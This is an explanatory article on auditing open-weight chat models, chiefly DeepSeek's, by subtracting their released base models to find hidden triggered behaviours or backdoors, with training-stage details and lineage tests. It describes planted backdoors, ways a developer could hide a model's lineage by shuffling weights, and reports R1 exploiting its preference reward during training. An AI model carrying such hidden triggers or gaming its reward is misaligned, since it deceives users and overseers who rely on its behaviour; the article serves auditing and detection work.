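# Comparing a developer's chat model with its own released base model to find hidden behaviour

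## What are a base model and a chat model, and what is learned by comparing them?

A base model is the large language model a developer publishes after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large text collection. Given the start of a document, it continues the text. A chat model is a base model that the developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The term also includes reasoning models and agents. Some developers publish both base and chat models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek is the standard example. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it calls the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and the chat model DeepSeek-V3, and reports that it trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base.

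Anyone who can download both models can compare them. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show a programmer which lines of a file have changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it as the study of how fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. Auditors use it more narrowly, to find out whether the developer added an undisclosed behaviour, especially one that appears only under some condition, which ordinary testing could easily miss.

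### How a base model becomes a chat model

Pretraining has a simple objective. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), it maximises

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \right]$$

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, x is a text from the collection, and the sum adds up how probable the model made each token given the tokens before it. Nobody labels the text or marks the right answers. Grammar, facts and the beginnings of reasoning come in because they help with the prediction, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits pretraining with all three. For Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs,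 code and other sources. The institute released the data and the intermediate models of every stage, so Olmo 3 shows the whole sequence in the open.

Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, a mix of the best pretraining material, maths and code problems, question-answer pairs, instruction data and "thinking traces" (written-out chains of reasoning). The team included the instruction data and thinking traces to prepare the model for later training. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, taught it to handle long documents. Usage of the term "mid-training" varies. *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of base models, treats it as a late sub-stage of pretraining, while *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) treats it as a bridge between pretraining and the later stages. A comparison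 depends on which stage the published base model comes from. Developers usually publish the model after mid-training, as with Olmo 3 Base, so a "base model" may already have seen a good deal of instruction-like text.

Everything after the base model goes by the name of post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on prompts paired with good answers. The objective in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* looks almost the same as before. With x now the prompt and y the answer, training maximises the average, over all the pairs, of

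$$\log P_{\theta}(y_1 \mid x) + \log P_{\theta}(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \log P_{\theta}(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) + \dots$$

The sum has one term for each token of the answer and none for the prompt. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the older one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, also counts prediction errors only on the assistant's tokens. The model therefore learns to produce answers but is not trained to write questions. A base model given "What is the capital of Peru?" may well continue with a second quiz question, but after supervised fine-tuning it answers "Lima".

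Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has rated one answer better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the log-likelihood of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. This mostly changes which answers the model favours among those it could already give. For example, Ettinger and colleagues picked pairs that encouraged short replies for the Instruct version of Olmo 3.

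In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The OLMo 2 study used maths problems and instruction-following tasks that a program can check, with a reward of ten times the checker's score. It also applied a small penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the model near its starting point. There is no file of model answers to read afterwards, so anyone who wants to know what this stage rewarded needs the prompts and the scoring rule.

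Distillation trains one model to imitate the output probabilities of another. DeepSeek now relies on it heavily. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the company first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then distils more than ten of them into one final model by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \cdot D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\theta} \parallel \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

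The final model $\pi_\theta$ writes a text, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialist models $\pi_{E_i}$, each weighted by $w_i$. A chat model trained this way can learn behaviours from unpublished specialists.

Each of these stages starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one moment of training. In the OLMo 2 study, supervised fine-tuning started from the model at the end of mid-training, preference training started from the fine-tuned model, and two rounds of reinforcement learning followed. If a developer releases only a base model and a chat model, comparing them shows only the combined effect of all the training in between.

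### Weights, activations and logits

The weights (or parameters) of a model are the numbers that training adjusts. They sit in large matrices, and once training ends they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text: each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, transforms it with its matrices and passes the result on. In Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model that Minder and colleagues studied, that list has 2,304 entries per token. At the end of the last layer the model gives every possible next token a score, the logit. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

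$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is thus about 7.4 times as probable.

### Conditional behaviour, triggers and backdoors

A conditional behaviour appears only when the input meets some condition, called the trigger. For example, a cooking assistant might answer in rhyme only when the user's message contains the word "teapot". Someone who tested it on a thousand questions about bread, none of which mentioned a teapot, would report that it never rhymes. A trigger can also be a topic, a date, a language, or a combination of these.

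Most conditional behaviour is ordinary, such as when a question in Spanish triggers a reply in Spanish. A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone planted deliberately and that stays hidden on ordinary inputs. The teapot rule would be a backdoor if an employee had secretly added rhymed answers to the fine-tuning data, but an accident if the training text happened to contain many nursery rhymes about teapots. The assistant's answers could be identical in both cases, so finding a conditional behaviour doesn't show that someone intended it.

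### The comparison as a subtraction

For every matrix in the two models one can write

$$W_{\text{chat}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W$$

where ΔW is the weight difference. As algebra this is trivial, and it holds for any two matrices of the same shape. It becomes informative because post-training started from the base model's own weights, so that ΔW adds up all the adjustments made since.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B one after another with the corresponding layers of the chat version. The hybrids still worked, which suggests that the two models stay closely matched. With half the layers replaced, the model had begun to follow instructions but kept the base model's blunter manner. When asked who had trained them, the early hybrids named OpenAI and ChatGPT, and the answer changed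 to Gemma and Google only after about 20 to 25 layers had been replaced. Dumas and colleagues guess that the chat layers supplied the idea of being a chatbot and the base layers filled in the chatbot most familiar from their training text.

An auditor can compare the two models' weights, activations or outputs. The weight difference ΔW can be computed without any input, while the differences in activations, $h_{\text{chat}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$, and in outputs, such as the logits, depend on the text x that the auditor feeds to both models. If post-training added the teapot rule, something in ΔW encodes it whether or not anyone ever types "teapot", but it is mixed with everything else that post-training taught, and nothing marks which part is the rule. The outputs are far easier to read. On a message with a teapot in it, the chat model would give rhyming words much higher logits than the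 base model does. On other messages the outputs might show no sign of the rule, so the auditor has to find the trigger by chance or use a method that searches for it. Activations fall in between, since a model may represent a condition internally before the condition changes what it writes, though this too requires an input that activates the representation.

### Why auditors want the difference

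DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. No one can read through a model that large and list what it does. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the task to searching a million lines of code for security flaws without knowing what they look like, and notes that programmers avoid this by reviewing only the lines an update has changed. Minder and colleagues likewise expect the changes from fine-tuning to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining.

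The figures mostly support them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two small open models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training made up about 0.7 per cent of the total. For SmolLM3, the corresponding figures are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion, or about 0.3 per cent. Post-training took under 0.2 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training GPU hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

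But post-training's share of training is growing. Token counts also understate reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into text that the model writes for itself. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which added about 4,700 GPU-days, compared with roughly 43,000 for the base model. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports a much larger share. It claims in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training this coding model took more computation than pretraining its base model. For the later Composer 2.5, it says that 85 per cent of the computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open base model. These are a company's statements about its own products, and computation is only a rough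 guide to how much a model changed. Still, an auditor should not assume that a 2026 agent differs only slightly from its base.

Even a modest difference between the models takes work to interpret. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can bring up thousands of candidate features, of which few may matter. The analogy with software is also conditional, because Anthropic recommends comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version when the auditor already trusts the earlier model. An auditor lacks that trust when both models come from the same unfamiliar developer.

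Most of the published work comes from researchers at universities and AI companies. Minder and colleagues, for example, worked at institutions in Switzerland, France and the United States, and the Anthropic project came out of the company's fellowship programme. Foreign models raise the question of hidden behaviour because people build on them without having seen the training data. Cursor, for instance, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*. A developer is subject to the laws and pressures of its own country, and users elsewhere may wonder whether its models treat certain topics or people differently as a result. The method works on any developer that publishes the weights, in any country. When Anthropic's researchers compared chat models from different developers, they found a feature in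 Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled pro-government censorship. Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it produced strong claims of US superiority, although suppressing it had no notable effect. The researchers could not tell whether either developer had intended the behaviour or it came from the training data.

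Subtraction removes whatever both models share, including anything that the developer had already put into the base model.

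## Which Chinese developers publish base models, and what do those checkpoints contain?

Most large Chinese developers of open models have published at least one base model, but they do not publish one with every release. Often they release a base model at the start of a new generation and then update only the chat model, so an auditor examining the newest version may have to compare it with an older base model or an earlier chat model. The base model may also have learned a good deal about behaving like an assistant before post-training.

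### Which releases have a base model

The table covers DeepSeek's main releases up to September 2026 and selected 2025 releases from other developers.

| Developer | Release | Published base model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (2024) | V3-Base |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 (2025) | V3.1-Base |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (2025) | Unconfirmed, though DeepSeek reports scores for a V3.2-Base |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash and V4-Pro previews (April 2026) | V4-Flash-Base and V4-Pro-Base |
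| DeepSeek | V4-Pro-0813 (August 2026) | Model card mentions no new base |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | Unconfirmed, though the model card has a section of base-model scores |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Bases for 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B; none for 32B and 235B-A22B |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | Kimi-K2-Base |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | No new base |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air | A base for each |
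| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4.6 | No new base |
| MiniMax | M1 and M2 | None |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B and MiMo-V2-Flash | A base for each |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B | Two bases, with and without synthetic instruction data |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B and the 0.5B to 7B models | A base for each, under the name "Pretrain" |

Alibaba did not release the bases of its largest Qwen3 models, the 32B and the 235B-A22B. The 32B is the largest that uses all its parameters for every token. The 235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. Among the other developers, a model's size is a poor guide to whether its base is public. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, and both have a public base, while the much smaller MiniMax M2 has none. Whether the model is an update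 is a better guide, since GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and V4-Pro-0813 were all released without a new base. With so few developers, this is a rough pattern at best.

An auditor cannot substitute an older base model for a missing one. Moonshot says it built Kimi K2.5 by further pretraining Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. K2-Base had itself been trained on roughly as many tokens. Subtracting K2-Base from K2.5 would therefore mix the effects of a second pretraining run with those of the post-training that the auditor wanted to isolate. Anyone auditing a 2026 model such as Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 has to check the developer's page for that model's own base and for any earlier model it was built from.

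DeepSeek's V4 preview includes a base model for each of its two chat models. The *DeepSeek-V4* collection on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists them as V4-Flash-Base and V4-Pro-Base. Few people use the base models. A few weeks after the release, the site showed 2.97 million downloads for V4-Pro and 11,400 for V4-Pro-Base. DeepSeek's model card lists the same parameter count for each base model and its chat model but different number formats, which complicates subtracting one model's weights from the other's.

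The August update is harder to compare with the April base model. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a copy of the model repackaged by a company that makes fine-tuning software, reproduces DeepSeek's model card. The card describes V4-Pro-0813 as the official release that replaces the preview, and reports large gains in agent work. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example, the score rose from 12.8 to 62.7. The card adds that the new version keeps the preview's "model structure", with an extra module that speeds up text generation. The matrices therefore mostly have the same shapes, so an auditor can subtract the April base from the August release. But DeepSeek may have continued pretraining between April and August, in which case the difference would include that training too. An auditor can still isolate the update by subtracting the April preview from the August release, and then subtract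 the April base from the April preview.

The "Base model" field on Hugging Face names the model an upload was made from, which has often already gone through post-training. Unsloth's page, for example, lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a chat model, in that field.

Developers may also release a model's weights later than its API, the paid interface through which programs send requests to the model. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, at first found the August model only through an API, then added that the weights had appeared on Hugging Face as an 893-gigabyte download. An API can also start serving a different model under the same name. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, reports in its introduction to the new V4.1-Flash that DeepSeek would use that model to answer all API requests for V4-Pro from 14 September. After that date, an auditor who tested "V4-Pro" through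 the API against V4-Pro-Base would be comparing V4.1-Flash with a base model of a different size.

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion, so neither of the April base models matches V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's model card includes an evaluation of base models, but a company can evaluate a checkpoint without publishing it. DeepSeek released a later version, V4.1-Flash-1017, in October.

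A proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce could affect future releases. It would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models internationally, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Brand and Lambert think people overreacted, because the proposal provides for automatic approval of open-source technology.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

V3 is unusually well documented for a commercial model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the training down by stage, in hours on Nvidia's H800 chips:

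| Stage | GPU hours | Share of total | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 95.6% | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | 4.3% | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.18% | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 100% | $5.576 million |

Post-training's share is thus

$$\frac{5}{2664 + 119 + 5} = \frac{5}{2788} \approx 0.0018$$

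DeepSeek trained on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs. At that size, pretraining would take about 54 days and post-training about two and a half hours.

The 5,000 hours may understate the effort behind V3's post-training. DeepSeek's table excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the company used other models to generate much of the post-training data. The supervised fine-tuning set had 1.5 million examples. The answers for mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles came from an internal version of the reasoning model R1 and from specialist models that DeepSeek had trained for each field. The 5,000 hours may not include the training of those models.

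DeepSeek's method for producing the reasoning examples is relevant to the search for conditional behaviour. R1's answers were accurate but long-winded and badly formatted, and DeepSeek wanted the accuracy without the length and poor formatting. It first trained a specialist model on two kinds of example. One paired a problem with its original answer. The other paired the problem and a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, with R1's answer. The system prompt asked for reflection and checking. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, using highly random sampling so that the specialist's answers mixed both styles. After a few hundred steps, its answers included reflection and checking even without the system prompt. DeepSeek kept the best of these answers as training data for V3.

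In effect, the system prompt began as a trigger, and reinforcement learning made the behaviour appear without it. Although nothing about this was hidden, it shows that a behaviour can depend on a trigger in an unpublished intermediate model but not in the released one. Comparing V3-Base with V3 would show the habit of checking answers, but not that it was once tied to a particular prompt.

DeepSeek also built V3.1-Base from V3-Base. According to its release notes, it continued training the older checkpoint on 630 billion tokens in a phase with medium-length documents and 209 billion in a phase with very long ones. The original V3 was trained on about 63 billion tokens in each of these phases, based on the batch sizes and step counts in its report. An auditor of V3.1 should therefore compare it with V3.1-Base, because a comparison with V3-Base would mix the effects of about 840 billion tokens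 of continued pretraining with those of post-training.

### R1-Zero and R1, two more descendants of V3-Base

R1-Zero is useful for comparison because DeepSeek applied only one kind of training to it. As the *DeepSeek-R1* paper explains, the company skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight from V3-Base to reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward for reaching the right result and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. Training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

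$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer i and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines whether training makes that answer more or less probable. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on V3-Base producing a good answer at least occasionally.

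During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. The model generated all of these answers itself, with no written examples to copy, so the difference between V3-Base and R1-Zero comes from the questions, the rewards and the model's own attempts.

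R1 took a longer route, and DeepSeek gave names to the checkpoints along the way:

- **Dev1** followed supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand "cold-start" examples, written in a conversational style of reasoning.
- **Dev2** followed a first round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
- **Dev3** followed another round of supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems, and DeepSeek kept only answers that were correct. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition", meaning questions about the model itself.
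- **R1** followed a final round of reinforcement learning with 1,700 steps. General instructions and rewards for preferred answers came in only during the last 400.

DeepSeek guided that last part with scores from two reward models. The first learned to judge helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had rated. The second learned to judge safety from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under DeepSeek's predetermined guidelines. DeepSeek said it stopped after 400 steps because the model began to exploit the preference reward with longer training.

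V3, R1-Zero and R1 were all trained from V3-Base, so each can be compared with it. V3 and R1 are not independent, because V3 learned reasoning from the R1 series and R1 reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for non-reasoning tasks. If all three models showed an odd behaviour that V3-Base did not, that would not establish that V3 and R1 had each developed it separately. R1-Zero is better separated, since its training included no written answers from either.

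### V4 and its specialist teachers

For V4, DeepSeek pretrained the smaller Flash model on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion, more than twice as many as V3. Post-training changed more fundamentally. The earlier pipeline ended with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, which V4 replaced with distillation from the specialist models.

DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for length. V4 therefore has three modes: it can answer directly, reason first, or reason at great length. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek replaced its separate reward models with the model in training, which scores answers against written criteria. DeepSeek says that this needs only a small set of human judgements. Because the model acts as its own judge, part of the standard it was trained to meet is inside a specialist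 that nobody outside the company has.

During distillation, the final model learns from the specialists' probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, which carry more information than a set of sample answers would. If a specialist gave an unusual phrase a probability of 2 per cent, the phrase might never appear in a small sample of its answers, but distillation would still push the final model towards that probability.

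The method is also meant to make the final model follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code. A comparison of V4-Pro-Base with V4-Pro will therefore turn up many changes that appear only on certain kinds of input, and nearly all of them will be ordinary. Some are triggered by special tokens that DeepSeek added to make the model do small jobs for the chat service, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search, writing a title for the conversation, or judging how authoritative the sources for an answer should be. Because these tokens are documented, they would make a good test of whether a diffing method can find hidden triggers.

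Outsiders have often suspected DeepSeek of distilling GPT or Claude as well. The V4 report "unsurprisingly" does not confirm this, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. It describes only in-house teachers. Comparing the base and chat models could show, for instance, that post-training made V4 sound more like Claude, but it would be hard to tell whether DeepSeek had used Claude as a teacher or trained on text that contained Claude's answers.

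V4.1-Flash is still trained with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then distillation. According to its model card, the important changes are in the data, especially the large numbers of automatically generated agent tasks and environments. So two releases with the same published training steps can have learned quite different things.

### Intermediate checkpoints

Developers save intermediate checkpoints during training in case a run crashes, but few publish them. Olmo 3 is the most complete recent release that includes them. Its training data is also public, so a researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can look at the text used to train the model between them.

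Some Chinese developers have also released intermediate checkpoints. In 2023 DeepSeek released checkpoints from the pretraining of its first language model, DeepSeek LLM, and Baichuan and Skywork did the same for 2023 models of their own. In 2025 the social media company Xiaohongshu released dots.llm1, a 142-billion-parameter model, with a checkpoint for every trillion tokens of pretraining. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B is the most helpful for studying post-training, because the company published the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, that version after reinforcement learning, and one trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. For V3 and V4, DeepSeek published only the models from before and after post-training. It reported scores for R1's intermediate versions, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, but did not release their weights.

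With a series, one large difference becomes several smaller ones. If $W_0$ is the base model, $W_n$ the chat model, and each stage started from the one before, then

$$W_n - W_0 = (W_1 - W_0) + (W_2 - W_1) + \dots + (W_n - W_{n-1})$$

The first and last checkpoints are enough to compute the total change on the left-hand side. The intermediate checkpoints also show which stage made a given change, and they reveal changes that later training reversed, which cancel out in the total.

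The R1 scores illustrate both points:

| Benchmark | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers the answer) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examination questions) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

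The first round of reinforcement learning brought most of the gain in mathematics and hardly changed how well the model followed instructions. The preference score rose by more than 25 points in the final round, the only one that used preference rewards. Dev2 and the finished R1 scored almost the same on C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese examinations (91.9 and 91.8), so comparing only those two would miss a drop of more than five points in between.

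These are benchmark scores, and an auditor would prefer the weights, but the same reasoning applies to a concealed behaviour. If the behaviour is absent after supervised fine-tuning and present after reinforcement learning, the auditor can stop searching the fine-tuning data and examine the rewards. A series of pretraining checkpoints can likewise help to date a behaviour that was already in the base model, but only to within the gap between checkpoints, which is a trillion tokens in Xiaohongshu's case.

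### What a base model has already learned

Recent base models have usually learned something about being an assistant, even though the word "base" suggests they were trained only on ordinary text.

Web pages are one way chatbot answers can get into a base model's training data. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It adds that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The company denies deliberately including such answers in the last phase of pretraining. Outsiders cannot check this because DeepSeek has not published the data. The explanation is plausible, though, because people have been pasting chatbot answers into forums and articles since 2022, and any large crawl of the web will pick some of them up.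 It would also fit what Dumas and colleagues saw in Gemma, where hybrids made mostly of base-model layers generated claims that OpenAI had trained them.

A base model can learn facts from such pages, but also how an assistant addresses a user, lays out an answer and refuses a request. If V3-Base can already continue a conversation in this style, the style will barely show up when an auditor subtracts V3-Base from V3, even though V3 uses it in every conversation. DeepSeek makes a similar point about reasoning. The pretraining data contained so much mathematics and code that V3-Base was trained on many worked solutions, and DeepSeek believes this is why it could generate plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from.

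For V4, the company filtered out web pages that looked batch-generated or templated. According to the report, it did this to protect the model's quality, since training on too much machine-written text can degrade a model. Such a filter would probably remove a site with ten thousand generated product descriptions, but it might well keep a single chatbot answer pasted into a forum thread.

The other reason is mid-training, where developers deliberately add instruction-like text, as with Olmo 3. DeepSeek added "agentic data" during V4's mid-training to improve its coding. The report doesn't describe this data in detail, but the term normally refers to records of a model working through a task by calling tools and reading the results. V4-Pro-Base may therefore already have much of V4-Pro's ability to act as an agent. If the agent in those records behaved differently in one kind of software project,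 for example, the base model may have learned that conditional behaviour too.

A trait can even come from the base and become visible only after post-training. R1-Zero sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of its reasoning. Nobody had rewarded it for that. DeepSeek's explanation is that V3-Base learned mostly from text in those two languages, and that the reward for correct answers gave R1-Zero no reason to stick to one. For R1 the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language:

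$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. An auditor who compared V3-Base with R1-Zero on mathematics problems would probably notice the language switching and might attribute it to reinforcement learning, even though the base model already had the tendency.

ByteDance released two 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS base models, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without, so that researchers could work with a base unaffected by that data. Comparing the two shows what the instruction data did before post-training began. DeepSeek's models have no such pair, so an auditor has to start from V4-Pro-Base, which already includes whatever it learned from its agentic data.

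## What does subtracting the weights show?

The weight difference is informative only if the chat model was trained from the published base, so an auditor should check this before subtracting V4-Pro-Base from V4-Pro.

### Checking the chat model's parentage

A model card usually names the base model that a chat model was trained from, but this is only the developer's claim. The weights provide separate evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so chance largely determines which hidden unit (a row of a matrix, which computes one of the layer's internal numbers) develops which function. A unit that reacts to French verbs might be row 17 in one model and row 4,000 in another trained separately. Further training adjusts the units but mostly leaves them in place, so each row of a chat model should correspond to the same row of its base.

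Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. For each layer, a program pairs every row in one model with the most similar available row in the other. If the models share their starting weights, row 1 mostly pairs with row 1 and row 2 with row 2. If they don't, the pairing looks like a shuffled deck. The rank correlation between the pairing and the original order gives a p-value, the probability that two independently initialised models would match at least this well by chance. The test then combines the p-values of all L layers:

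$$X = -2 \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell$$

For unrelated models, X averages 2L, which is 64 for a model with 32 layers. If every layer in that model had a p-value of 0.01, X would be about 295, which would almost never happen by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. Between Llama 2 and four of its descendants, the p-values were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic stores at full precision. One of the four, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Four models unrelated to Llama 2 had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. The team also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly classified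 them as independent.

A very low p-value is strong evidence that two models once had the same weights. But as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the test doesn't distinguish a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor. V3 and R1 should pass it against each other, since DeepSeek trained both from V3-Base. V3.1 should pass against V3-Base as well as against its actual base, V3.1-Base.

The test also can't rule out an unpublished step between the two checkpoints. Suppose DeepSeek saved the base model it later published, continued pretraining for another trillion tokens, and only then began post-training. The p-value would still be close to zero, as it was for Llemma, and the auditor would wrongly attribute anything learned from those tokens to post-training.

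A common ancestor can cause another problem. If the developer had started the chat model from an earlier checkpoint and then trained the published base further, the subtraction would give

$$W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}} = (W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{ancestor}}) - (W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{ancestor}})$$

If the released base model was trained further after the chat model branched off, subtracting its weights from the chat model's would also subtract the changes from that later training. Changes in the same direction in both models would partly cancel.

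A developer who wanted to conceal the relationship could shuffle the hidden units. Reordering the rows of one matrix and the corresponding columns of the next leaves every output unchanged, but it defeats the simple test and makes direct subtraction meaningless. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that handles shuffling. In the models they studied, each unit in the large middle part of a layer has two sets of incoming weights. The test matches one model's units to the other's twice, using the activations from a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like valid p-values, and it still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. The matching also shows how the units were reordered, so an auditor could undo the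 reordering before subtracting.

Some lineage tests need only the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same prompts to a suspected parent f and child g and count how often their next tokens agree:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{prompts on which } f \text{ and } g \text{ choose the same token}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test compares μ with how often the child agrees with each of a set of control models. It reports a relationship only if μ is significantly higher than all of these rates, after correcting for the number of comparisons. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed.

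These are good results for a test without access to the weights, but similar training data can make unrelated models agree, and heavy fine-tuning can make related models disagree. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities of pairs of models diverged, and found that CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, diverged from it more than two independently trained models did. When both sets of weights are available, as they are for DeepSeek, the weights are better evidence than the outputs.

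Newer methods give stronger statistical guarantees but don't solve the problem. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of candidate relatives designed to include all the true ones with a chosen probability. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) can test exactly whether a model's training was independent of an earlier model, but it requires the earlier model's training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

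### Putting both files in one number format

Once the chat model appears to have been trained from the base model, the auditor converts both files to the same number format. Compressed model files often store low-precision numbers with a scale factor for each block of the matrix, so the same weight can be stored in different ways. For example, a stored 3 with a scale of 0.01 and a stored 6 with a scale of 0.005 both represent a weight of 0.03. The auditor multiplies the stored numbers by their scales and writes the results in a precise format, such as 32-bit, before subtracting.

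The conversion cannot restore what rounding has removed, which is a serious problem for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* describes "FP4 quantization-aware training" during post-training, in which DeepSeek trained the model with some of its weights rounded to 4 bits so that it would work well in that format. These include the weights of the routed experts, the sub-networks among which the model distributes its tokens. The published base stores the same weights in 8 bits, so part of the difference between the two files comes from rounding.

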